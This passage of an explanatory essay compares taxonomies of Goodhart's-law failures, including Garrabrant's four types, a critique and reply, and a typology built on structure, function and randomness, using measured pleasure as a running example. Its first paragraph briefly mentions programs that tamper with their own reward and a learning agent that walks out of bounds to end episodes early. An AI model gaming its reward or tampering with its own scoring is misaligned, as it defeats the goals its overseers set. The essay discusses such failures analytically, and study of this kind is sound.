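The post also criticizes the adversarial type as too broad, since it covers executives who inflate reported earnings, programs that tamper with their own reward, and badly designed incentives. In one of the post's examples, a program was learning to cross a room where penalties were common and rewards hard to reach, so it learned to walk out of bounds and end the episode at once. This failure came from the scoring and involved no deception.

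In a reply below the post, the taxonomy paper's co-author accepts that the adversarial type was less clear than the others, but maintains that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This fits the builders who fake pleasure by exploiting the other three failures. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, since a fine can deter a builder but won't help when the scan is faulty.

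#### An alternative typology

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025) classifies failures by what the optimizer misunderstood. It starts from a causal diagram in which an intervention affects a target, which affects a measurement. The optimizer can be wrong about three aspects of this diagram.

| Mistake about | Meaning | Example with pleasure |
|---|---|---|
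| Structure | Which things cause which | Believing that dopamine causes pleasure |
| Function | How much one thing changes another | Extending the happiness equation in a straight line to a prize of a billion pounds |
| Randomness | How chance variation is distributed | Assuming normal errors when one scan in 1,000 is faulty |

The typology also sorts mistakes by how they arose. In a *learning failure*, the diagram was wrong from the beginning, as it was with dopamine. In a *transfer failure*, the diagram was right when researchers drew it, but circumstances changed, for instance because builders found out how the sensor works. In a *non-interference failure*, the optimizer's own action made the diagram wrong, as would happen if repeated use of a drug weakened the brain's opioid response. Combining the three mistakes with the three origins gives nine kinds of failure.

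Garrabrant's types fit into the scheme, though not neatly. Causal failure is a mistake about structure, extremal failure is a special case of a mistake about function, and adversarial failure is one way for the environment to change between learning and acting. Regressional failure is harder to place, because the scheme was designed for interventions and doesn't easily describe selection. Mateusz attributes it to a direct link from the intervention to the measurement that bypasses the target. That describes tampering with a scanner, but an optimizer that only picks the highest of 1,000 readings hasn't affected any of them.

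Classifying failures by the kind of mistake behind them is more helpful than Garrabrant's scheme for diagnosing a failure that has already happened, because knowing the kind of mistake helps researchers choose what to study next. It is less helpful for deciding how hard to optimize. A mistake about function can be harmless until the reading passes some boundary, while a mistake about structure can spoil the first experiment, and both can come from the same gap in what researchers know about the brain.
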